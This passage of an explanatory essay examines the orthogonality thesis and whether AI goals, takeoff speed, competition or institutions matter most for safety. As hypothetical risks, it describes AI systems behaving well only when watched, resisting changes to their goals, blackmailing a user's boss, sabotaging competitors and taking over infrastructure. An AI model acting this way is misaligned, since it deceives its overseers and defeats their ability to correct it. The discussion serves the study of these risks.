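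However, the machine could understand that its lies work because others are honest, and still go on lying. It would have made no mistake about how the world works. Kant would object that it was making an unjustified exception for itself, but this objection would change its behaviour only if it cared about justification.

Moral realists, who believe that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, have a more direct argument. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* imagines a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann, able to think hundreds of thousands of pages' worth of thoughts in minutes. The essay argues that such a mind would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and that if it were rational, it would start pursuing pleasure. But after considering the objections, the essay still puts the probability that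 the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 percent.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) points out that this view requires three things to be true. Moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must be compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. For example, someone who gives the first claim a 60 percent chance, the second 70 percent if the first is true, and the third 50 percent if both are true should give all three together a 21 percent chance.

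The third claim is probably the hardest to accept, because some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. A realist can reply that these people don't fully understand what they claim to know. The philosopher Peter Railton has pointed to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If they do, a system that learned about the world as well as people do might also acquire some moral sensitivity.

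All of this evidence comes from humans, however, and Bostrom argued that human minds form a small cluster among possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, although they seem very different to us. Conscience and cognition may develop together in human brains but not in a machine.

Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) gives another argument, which doesn't depend on moral facts. If human-friendly goals are too complicated for anyone to write down, a superintelligence will have to learn them. Petersen argues that a system still learning its final goals must reason about them. He adds that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning might automatically be ethical. For example, a program that copies and rewrites itself might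 have to consider the goals of its later versions, much as a person considers the goals of other people.

This is a good reason to expect a system with unfinished goals to reflect on them. But a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has little left to work out. Even a system with complicated goals can only reason from the material it has. If it learned its goals entirely from a drug cartel's records, it might make them perfectly consistent and still be dangerous.

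### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly every point on a graph of intelligence against final goals would represent a possible agent.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A system may also not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions prevents a very intelligent system from having a terrible goal.

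The thesis fits Hume's view that belief and desire are separate, but Bostrom didn't want it to depend on Hume. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, can motivate an agent all by themselves. He suggested three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever the belief motivates it to do.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the belief.
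- It might work so differently from us that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires, and yet pursue a goal very effectively.

Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would schedule an agonizing operation for next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday, although on Tuesday he would suffer and mind it as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man could still be brilliant at comparing surgeons and planning his schedule, and Bostrom meant only that kind of skill by "intelligence".

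The same distinction is meant to protect the thesis even if moral facts exist and everyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them. A system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully. It would then not be fully rational, but that would not make people in its way any safer. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis in similar terms and suggests that "efficiency" is a better word than "intelligence".

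This defence works, but it makes the thesis less informative. Bostrom's own definition of a superintelligence also requires general wisdom and social skills. Showing that a superb planner could lack moral understanding doesn't settle whether a system that also had wisdom and social skills would lack it.

### Possible minds and probable ones

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Suppose there were a thousand equally likely ways to build a superintelligence. The thesis could be true whether one of them produced a dangerous goal or 400 did, but the risk would be 0.1 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

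In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) criticizes people for moving between claims of different strength. The weakest is that a superintelligence won't necessarily be friendly. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly, so developers should be cautious. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed. Cooper thinks that moving from the first to the last exaggerates the danger. Cooper also points out that Armstrong argued only against the view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals, so someone can reject that view and still believe that intelligence makes good goals more likely.

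One possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any superintelligence must be good. Showing that catastrophe is likely requires evidence that developers' actual methods will often produce bad goals. It doesn't require the very strong claim that all goals are equally easy to build, which Bostrom didn't make. He wrote in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans, would be easy in practice.

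Nick Bostrom thought that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, but less obvious for a system that learns from human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value and very little about counting sand.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also considers a system whose final goal changes as it reflects, until it settles on a stable one. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that there are, say, twenty stable goals, of which three are good for people. Developers would then have to start the system close enough to one of those three, but they wouldn't have to specify the right goal exactly.

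### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Many people find the old stories about literal-minded machines silly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts the objection by Bill Hibbard and others that a system that mistook smiley faces for human happiness would hardly be intelligent, let alone superintelligent. They have a point, because a system that can outwit everybody on Earth can surely work out what people mean by "make us happy".

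"The genie knows, but doesn't care" is AI safety writers' name for the argument that a superintelligence could understand exactly what someone wants and still cause a disaster because it has other goals. The following reasoning overlooks that possibility. Suppose a man asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values. If the genie misunderstood the wish or was too weak to grant it, it wasn't superintelligent. If it hated him, someone must have made it hateful. It seems to follow that the result couldn't be a disaster.

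Someone can understand people well without caring about them. A con man may know his victim's hopes and fears better than her own family does, and he uses this knowledge to empty her bank account. One would expect an intelligent system to learn to understand people whatever its goal, because this is useful for almost any goal that involves dealing with them, while caring about people is useful for far fewer goals.

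A machine told to do what people really mean will follow that instruction as intended only if it already cares about what they mean, and its makers have to make it care while it is still weak enough to correct. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have built its earlier versions. Telling an early version to become friendly once it understands friendliness doesn't work either, because it would need a standard for what to become. A reliable way to make a system care about its makers' true intentions would itself solve the problem of friendliness.

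This argument predates today's language models, and part of it is out of date. It assumed that a machine would understand human wishes only after it had become too powerful to correct. Language models such as GPT-4o can already recognize a disastrous reading of a request, and their developers can still retrain them. Developers can also use that understanding in training, for example by having a model judge whether an action is what the user meant. This makes the task easier than it looked, but developers still have to make the system act on its understanding.

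### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In their view, this premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they take to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but they think the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ.

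They argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help. People, who have general intelligence, sometimes reconsider their goals on ethical grounds. A woman raised to believe that her purpose was to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless, and a superintelligence with general intelligence should be able to do the same. If it had only instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. AlphaZero plays Go and chess better than any human but poses no threat, because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

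To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to look beyond the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They imagine a much-improved Go program that works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, or improve its chances by killing everyone. They argue that a machine able to think so broadly should also be able to think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go, and that it is arbitrary to rule out these thoughts while allowing the others.

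Häggström replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but might not accept them. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone would not be bad. If it means "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", the machine may well agree that killing everyone would be bad, but it has no reason to care. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* argues that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals, not just that the system can reason about morality.

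Häggström uses the reasoning of the Gandhi story to argue that a paperclip maximizer that reflected on its goal would keep it, because it would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

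Even a pure paperclip maximizer might change its goal under pressure. In one example, a stronger AI threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, about the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer agrees, but only because this produces more paperclips.

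Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal of this kind, which a believer in the Tall Order would deny. The answer also covers only a machine with a single settled goal. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another. If the Go program also had a weaker goal of keeping promises, it could judge its plan to bribe its opponent by that goal. It might come to give promises more weight, or it might decide that they distracted from winning.

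The charge of ambiguity therefore doesn't defeat the argument for catastrophe. The argument's defenders can use "general intelligence" in both premises, as long as a generally intelligent system can examine its goals without having to replace them with moral ones. But Müller and Cannon are right that this assumption needs a separate defence, which defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals doesn't provide. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, though they deny that this would be a danger from general superintelligence.

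### Can intelligence exist without values?

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes the deeper objection that real intelligence can't be separated from values. An agent in the real world has far too many options to examine them all. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that it uses its values to decide what to ignore. In animals, for example, a bitter taste is unpleasant and is also a prediction that the food may be poisonous.

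Heylighen argues that language models solve the same problem by learning from human writing, which mixes facts and values. A model will complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". Asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it might suggest better machinery or new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest making paperclips out of human flesh at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and adds that forcing one to maximize a single measure would bring back the impossible search and make the model less intelligent.

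Heylighen's chess example counts against his argument. Programs such as Stockfish beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, because they can estimate which positions are promising. That estimate is a value in Heylighen's broad sense, since it determines which lines of play the program ignores, but it concerns only winning at chess. A capable system may need some values to decide what is relevant, but they don't have to include concern for people.

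Heylighen's account of evolution leads to the same conclusion. He says natural selection promotes selfishness, so animal intelligence includes many values that aren't especially kind. A lion watching a herd of zebras knows which facts are relevant, such as which zebra is limping.

His claim about language models is better supported, because they do learn facts and norms from the same texts. But those texts include thrillers, war memoirs and confessions, and a crime novel could plausibly continue with a careful plan for a murder. Heylighen describes how an AI trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects built-in safeguards to prevent obvious wrongs like this, though he acknowledges that people may get around them. Blackmail appears in thousands of stories, while hardly anyone has written about making paperclips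 out of people, so his two examples suggest that learning from human writing protects people better against bizarre crimes than against familiar ones.

For language models, the argument gives a good reason to doubt that every goal is equally easy to build. This is encouraging because developers who train on human writing start closer to human values than developers in the older stories did. But the argument doesn't show that a superintelligence with terrible values is impossible.

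### Whether a moral superintelligence would be friendly

Even if a superintelligence discovered the true morality and acted on it, people might not like the result. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and only pleasure and suffering mattered. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and other animals, which would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

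Hendrycks discusses this danger in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay about total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering and gives no species special treatment. If AIs can have feelings, and get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of electricity, then under this theory the electricity should go to them. Philosophers call the most extreme case a utility monster, a being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that, under the theory, it should receive everything. Hendrycks fears that AIs could become real utility monsters. He criticizes a compromise proposed by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which would give such beings 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent.

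Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and an AI gets 10 units of wellbeing from each while a human gets 1. Giving everything to AIs produces 1,000 units of wellbeing. A compromise that leaves humans 0.01 percent of the resources produces 999.91, a loss of less than a hundredth of one percent. A superintelligence with any doubt about utilitarianism might accept that loss, and 0.01 percent of a large enough universe could support people very well. A superintelligence with no such doubt would still give everything to AIs, because that produces more wellbeing.

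The AI Frontiers essay presents people in AI companies as at least as great a concern as the machines. It cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay acknowledges that many utilitarians would reject extinction as a goal, but warns that some might still accept a risk of it to create an enormous number of happy AIs. For example, these utilitarians might release an AI capable of taking over if the public voted to keep AIs under human control.

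A utilitarian has good reasons not to do this. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals might fill the universe with something that feels nothing. The essay also relies heavily on how appalling most people would find its utilitarian conclusions. Their reaction is a strong reason not to impose those conclusions on the public, but it doesn't prove them false, since many slaveholders would have been appalled by the idea of equality.

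Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This would explain why parents put their own children first, and it wouldn't require humanity to make way for AIs. But it might be dangerous to give to a superintelligence, which could feel more closely connected to its own copies than to any human.

Kant's ethics would be safer for people in this respect, because it forbids using a person merely as a means, and turning someone into hedonium would surely count. So even if greater intelligence brings better values, whether a superintelligence is friendly depends on which morality is true, which philosophers have not settled. Häggström points out that if utilitarianism is true but machines aren't compelled to follow it, their designers will have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.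 Designers who choose humanity will have to make people's welfare a specific goal of the system, however intelligent it is.

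## Whether speed, competition or institutions matter more than goals

Designers who want a system to care about people's welfare need time to get that goal right, and they may not have enough. Some writers therefore think the speed of AI development matters more than any goal the designers have in mind. Others put more weight on how many rivals are building AI, or on the governments, companies and laws around it.

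"Speed" can mean how fast a system thinks, how long takeoff lasts or how soon superintelligence arrives. A system can be fast in one sense and slow in another. It might think a million times faster than a person but arrive only in 2100, after a takeoff that lasted thirty years.

### How fast a system thinks

A faster system reaches its result sooner, but its goal determines what that result is. Suppose that finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease takes a thousand years of human thought and no new experiments. A friendly system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would find the cure in a year, and one that thinks ten thousand times faster would find it in about five weeks. An unfriendly system could instead work on a plan for getting rid of people, and extra speed would help it finish that sooner too.

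An unfriendly system might not need to think especially fast. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* suggested that even a system of human-level intelligence might take over the world if it could copy itself across the Internet and seize control of infrastructure. Tomasik was responding to J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace the world economy, and would do better to specialize and sell its services. Tomasik found this convincing, but he noted that selling a useful service would also help an AI spread, because many people would install it. The AI might then quietly sabotage its competitors or persuade people to give it access to sensitive systems.

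Thinking speed would still change the balance of power. If a human-level AI thought 10,000 times faster than a person, and its output rose in proportion, it could do the work of 10,000 engineers, and copies of it could do even more. Tomasik considered this one of the best arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans, but he also expected people to have fast, less capable AIs helping them by then. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading sent prices into a spiral too fast for anyone to follow, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped it.

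Fast thinkers also have to wait for slow experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled an agent that tests ideas one at a time. A fraction r of the ideas on its list are productive. The agent picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of choosing a productive one is:

β + (1 − β)r

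Luuk measures intelligence with β, which is 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligence. If one idea in ten is productive, their chances of choosing a productive one are 0.19 and 0.91, so the superintelligence makes progress 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it can't be more than 9 times as fast, because 9 is the ratio of the two values of β. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were quick, as in software.

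Waiting for permission reduces the advantage further. When Luuk made agents wait for authorization at ten points in a software task, the superintelligence's lead over the ordinary agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Because the superintelligence wastes so little time on bad ideas, the waits take up a much larger share of its time than of the ordinary agent's.

The limit of 9 depends on how Luuk defines intelligence. An agent in this model can choose well from a list, but it can't invent a quicker test or run a thousand tests at once. Luuk accepts that slow experiments protect us much less where everything happens in software, and that a system might exploit flaws in existing infrastructure without discovering anything new. Luuk also assumes that the agent would quickly misuse any catastrophic power it gained, but whether a real system would do so depends on its goals.

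### How fast takeoff goes

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether takeoff would be sudden. Yudkowsky thought one project might have an insight that let its AI improve itself to superintelligence before anyone could catch up, a scenario that became known as "foom". Hanson expected many projects to advance together and borrow from one another, as companies do in an economy.

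In a later post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson, who had been an AI researcher for nine years, said he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. He argued that to get far ahead in learning overall, a project would have to get ahead in hundreds of separate kinds of learning, which a small team would struggle to do.

Yudkowsky argued that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level might soon pass Einstein's. In 2016 he also cited the AI company DeepMind, which had built a single program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without needing an expert on each game. Its Go program, AlphaGo, had also overtaken commercial Go programs without using their makers' work.

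Tomasik replied that few people had tried hard to write programs for most of those Atari games. DeepMind's program played Ms. Pac-Man worse than humans do, and scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of curiosity. Go is also a very simple world, with a small board and exact rules. A system dealing with the real world would probably depend on other people's data and tools for a long time.

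Part of the disagreement is about what happens once AIs do the work of improving AI. In the simplest version of the argument, human engineers raise an AI's intelligence, I, by a constant amount each year, while an AI that improves itself raises it in proportion to the intelligence it already has:

dI/dt = c (humans do the work)

dI/dt = kI (the AI does the work)

The second equation gives exponential growth, but Tomasik points out that the constants matter. Suppose an AI has an intelligence of 100, human engineers can add 10 points a year, and k is 0.05. Working alone, the AI would at first add only about 5 points a year and would take 25 years to overtake what the engineers would have achieved. If k were 1, the AI would reach 272 after one year. The equation doesn't determine k, which might fall as the remaining problems got harder. Tomasik adds that the world economy has long improved itself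 exponentially without exploding.

Events since then partly support both sides. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. General-purpose models made this progress, as Yudkowsky's side would suggest. But Amodei also says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

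The speed of takeoff affects whose goals matter. After a sudden takeoff in one laboratory, one system's goals might decide nearly everything. A gradual takeoff gives governments, customers and competing AIs more influence. Goals still matter in that case, because people would eventually be unable to keep up and would have to hand power to AIs they trusted, or to software copies of human minds.

Tomasik thinks a single agent or a stable alliance would probably end up in control, because a ruler that can reprogram its servants does not need to fear a revolt. If so, an unfriendly system could take control whether the process lasted a week or fifty years.

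### Whether people would find a mistake in time

The best argument for caring about takeoff speed is that people need time to discover that a system's goal is wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well. Researchers now have to guess what form advanced AI will take, but in a slow takeoff they could study systems much more like the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the problem coming, and total safety work might grow perhaps hundreds of times over.

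A slower takeoff gives developers more chances to discover that a system's goal is flawed. Suppose a developer reviews a system every three months, and each review has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw in the system's goal. A six-month takeoff allows two reviews, and the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. With a 24-month takeoff, there are eight reviews, and the chance that all of them miss it falls to 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent.

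| Chance that one review finds the flaw | Flaw still hidden after 6 months | Flaw still hidden after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 49% | 6% |
| 80% | 4% | less than 0.001% |

If the reviews can't detect the flaw, the extra 18 months make no difference. Reviews could miss it if a system behaved well because it knew its makers were watching. Two much better reviews are more likely to find the flaw than eight ordinary ones.

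The calculation assumes that the reviews fail independently, but real reviews may all miss the same flaws. If half of all flaws are undetectable by any review, a flaw has about a 53 percent chance of surviving all 24 months. Even a flaw that is found may not be fixed, because the system might resist having its goal changed, or a company with a competitor close behind might release the system anyway.

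In this example, a slower takeoff helps by giving people more chances to replace a bad goal with a good one. If the goal was right from the start, a slower takeoff only delays the benefits. Speed therefore has much of its effect through goals, so it is odd to ask which matters more. Speed also has other effects, such as how long workers have to find new jobs, but these are mostly separate from whether a superintelligence would be friendly.

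Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally try to slow it, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. They reasoned that a slow takeoff would attract plenty of other researchers, so a few extra researchers now would matter most if takeoff turned out to be fast.

They also suggested that AI modelled closely on the brain might be preferable to a more transparent design, because it would be harder to understand and so might be less able to improve itself quickly. In the example, this would mean more reviews but worse ones. The table suggests that this could be a bad trade, especially if the reviews became too poor to find anything.

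Tomasik lists some advantages of a fast takeoff. It is more likely to leave one system in charge, which would prevent a disastrous war between AIs. A very careful group might also control a fast takeoff better than quarrelling committees would control a slow one, but this advantage depends on the careful group reaching superintelligence first.

### How soon superintelligence should arrive

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought a friendly superintelligence should come soon. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks. A friendly one could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it unaided and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. He concluded that the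 way to minimize the total risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20 percent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. But if researchers used the delay to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, and waiting would be slightly safer. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

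Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that waiting would make things worse. He wrote that as computers become more powerful, building an AI takes less skill, but making it friendly takes no less. The first people able to build one would have to be brilliant, so they would have a good chance of understanding friendliness too. Later, any good programmer might manage it, and eventually somebody might create an AI by accident. He concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was soon after computers became powerful enough.

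He also expected that even a project in a great hurry would need less than a tenth as much programming time for friendliness as for the rest of the AI, so a careful project wouldn't fall far behind a careless one. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that developers could produce AI by methods such as directed evolution instead of designing it. Friendliness would then take up most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive this if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

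Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected legislators to choose rules that sounded strict, such as laws no AI could override, over rules that worked. He compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring well-organized code. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked well organized. He also thought a ban was impossible because computers would keep improving until some other country, a small faction or a lone hacker could build AI. He warned that people who try to avoid every danger may end up in greater danger. They might reject a plan with a 20 percent risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5 percent chance of no risk and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk, which is an overall risk of 85.5 percent.

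He has since reversed his position on a ban. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by military action if necessary. His earlier reasoning helps to explain the change. Companies now train AI with enormous amounts of computing power, which is closer to the exception in his earlier argument than to its main case, and he no longer thinks making an AI friendly adds only a little work. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence friendly, building one first has no advantage.

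Ben Goertzel (2015), in his essay *Superintelligence*, described Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Considering only the interests of people alive now, Bostrom found that it would often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Everyone alive today will die of something without new medicine, and a long delay would mean more of them die before it arrives. The calculation would be different if it included the future generations that extinction would prevent.

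Another objection to delay is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to assume that people will solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and that fear of very improbable disasters shouldn't hold up the expected benefits of AI. This is reasonable if the disasters are that improbable. But one reason to expect a solution is that people will work on the problem, and that work may take longer than building the machine.

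### Competition and the ace of spades

If several groups build superintelligences, the goals of any one system might seem to matter less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that having several powerful systems would keep something closer to the existing balance of power, give people more time to act, and make a single hidden flaw less likely to cause a catastrophe. However, they weren't sure that many systems would be better overall.

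Yudkowsky thought that having many superintelligences would give humanity more chances to fail. He compared it to turning over cards, where "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades". He imagined each new superintelligence founding its own society with its own idea of friendliness. Most of these societies would be good, a few would keep to themselves while doing terrible things to their inhabitants, and eventually one would attack all the others.

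If each new superintelligence independently had a 1 in 52 chance of being such an aggressor, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent among the first ten and 86 percent among the first hundred. Whether this would be fatal depends on whether the others could stop it. Yudkowsky assumed that the aggressor would conquer everyone who didn't already have impregnable defences. But if defence were easy, he thought, nobody could rescue the victims inside a cruel society. He therefore expected a friendly superintelligence to become a kind of operating system for the Solar System, leaving people alone unless they tried to harm somebody.

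Relying on one superintelligence is like drawing a single card. The chance of drawing the ace, which stands for a hostile system, is only about 2 percent, but nobody would be left to oppose that system. A hundred systems would be safer if 99 friendly ones could reliably contain an aggressor, and more dangerous otherwise. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his preference depended on such predictions and that he would drop it if they proved wrong. Even with many systems, goals would matter a great deal, because people's safety would depend on enough of the powerful ones being willing to protect them.

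Competition also affects how carefully people build each system. Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI might slow its own improvement so that its programmers could check it, but only for as long as the project's lead allowed. A project six months ahead could spend five months on checks and stay ahead, but eight months would let a careless competitor overtake it. Competition can therefore determine what goals the first superintelligence has, even if every developer would prefer to be careful.

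### Slow adoption and institutions

Some critics doubt that AI will advance so abruptly, because the world takes a long time to absorb new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since their owners first had to reorganize the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They think the outcome depends on how much power people give AI systems, and that people can keep control over this even as the systems become more capable.

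On this view, people would notice a badly flawed goal long before the system could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would take it out of service. A system would have to behave well in many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one.

This argument explains well why a clumsy paperclip maximizer would be stopped early. It works less well for a system that knows it is being tested, which would buy the paperclips and obey the traffic laws. Adoption can also be fast when no outside institution has to approve it. An AI company can use a new model to write its own code as soon as it likes, but a hospital would need approval before using the same model to choose treatments.

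Slow institutions can also make people less safe. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system, people have time to find the system's faults. But careless developers can do damage during the ten years a legislature takes to pass a safety law. How far institutions protect people therefore depends partly on whether they are slower to adopt AI or to regulate it.

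### Losing influence to obedient machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people might lose control of their future even if every AI did as it was told. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI systems replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them.

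Countries that get most of their money from oil show how citizens might lose influence over their government. Rulers there depend less on taxpayers and so often have less reason to listen to them. If a government got nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies, and machines staffed its army and police, strikes and protests by ordinary citizens might no longer have much effect.

Most people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if no AI rebelled. For example, a manager might ask an AI to cut costs, and it replaces the staff. A minister might ask for a way to win a dispute with an AI company's competitors, and the government becomes a little more dependent on that company. Each system would do what its user asked, but after thirty years most people would have little influence left. They might still be comfortable, with whatever protection property and law gave them,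 but they would depend on the goodwill of institutions that no longer needed them.

Slowing takeoff wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the process is already gradual. Reviewing each system for a flawed goal wouldn't be enough either, since every system might pass. This kind of disempowerment is therefore the clearest case in which circumstances can outweigh the goals of individual machines.

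The argument is strongest against the idea that an AI is safe if it obeys its operator. A fully friendly superintelligence would care about the people affected by its operator's instructions, and might warn them that they were losing influence. But if it refused the instructions of an elected government, it would be taking another decision away from people in order to preserve their power to decide. Even if AI had better goals, people would still have to work out through their institutions who should be able to overrule whom.

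### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026 the argument about speed became a dispute between AI companies, politicians and critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Investors would have found this warning harder to ignore than two years of warnings from outside the industry, because Amodei was the head of a leading AI company.

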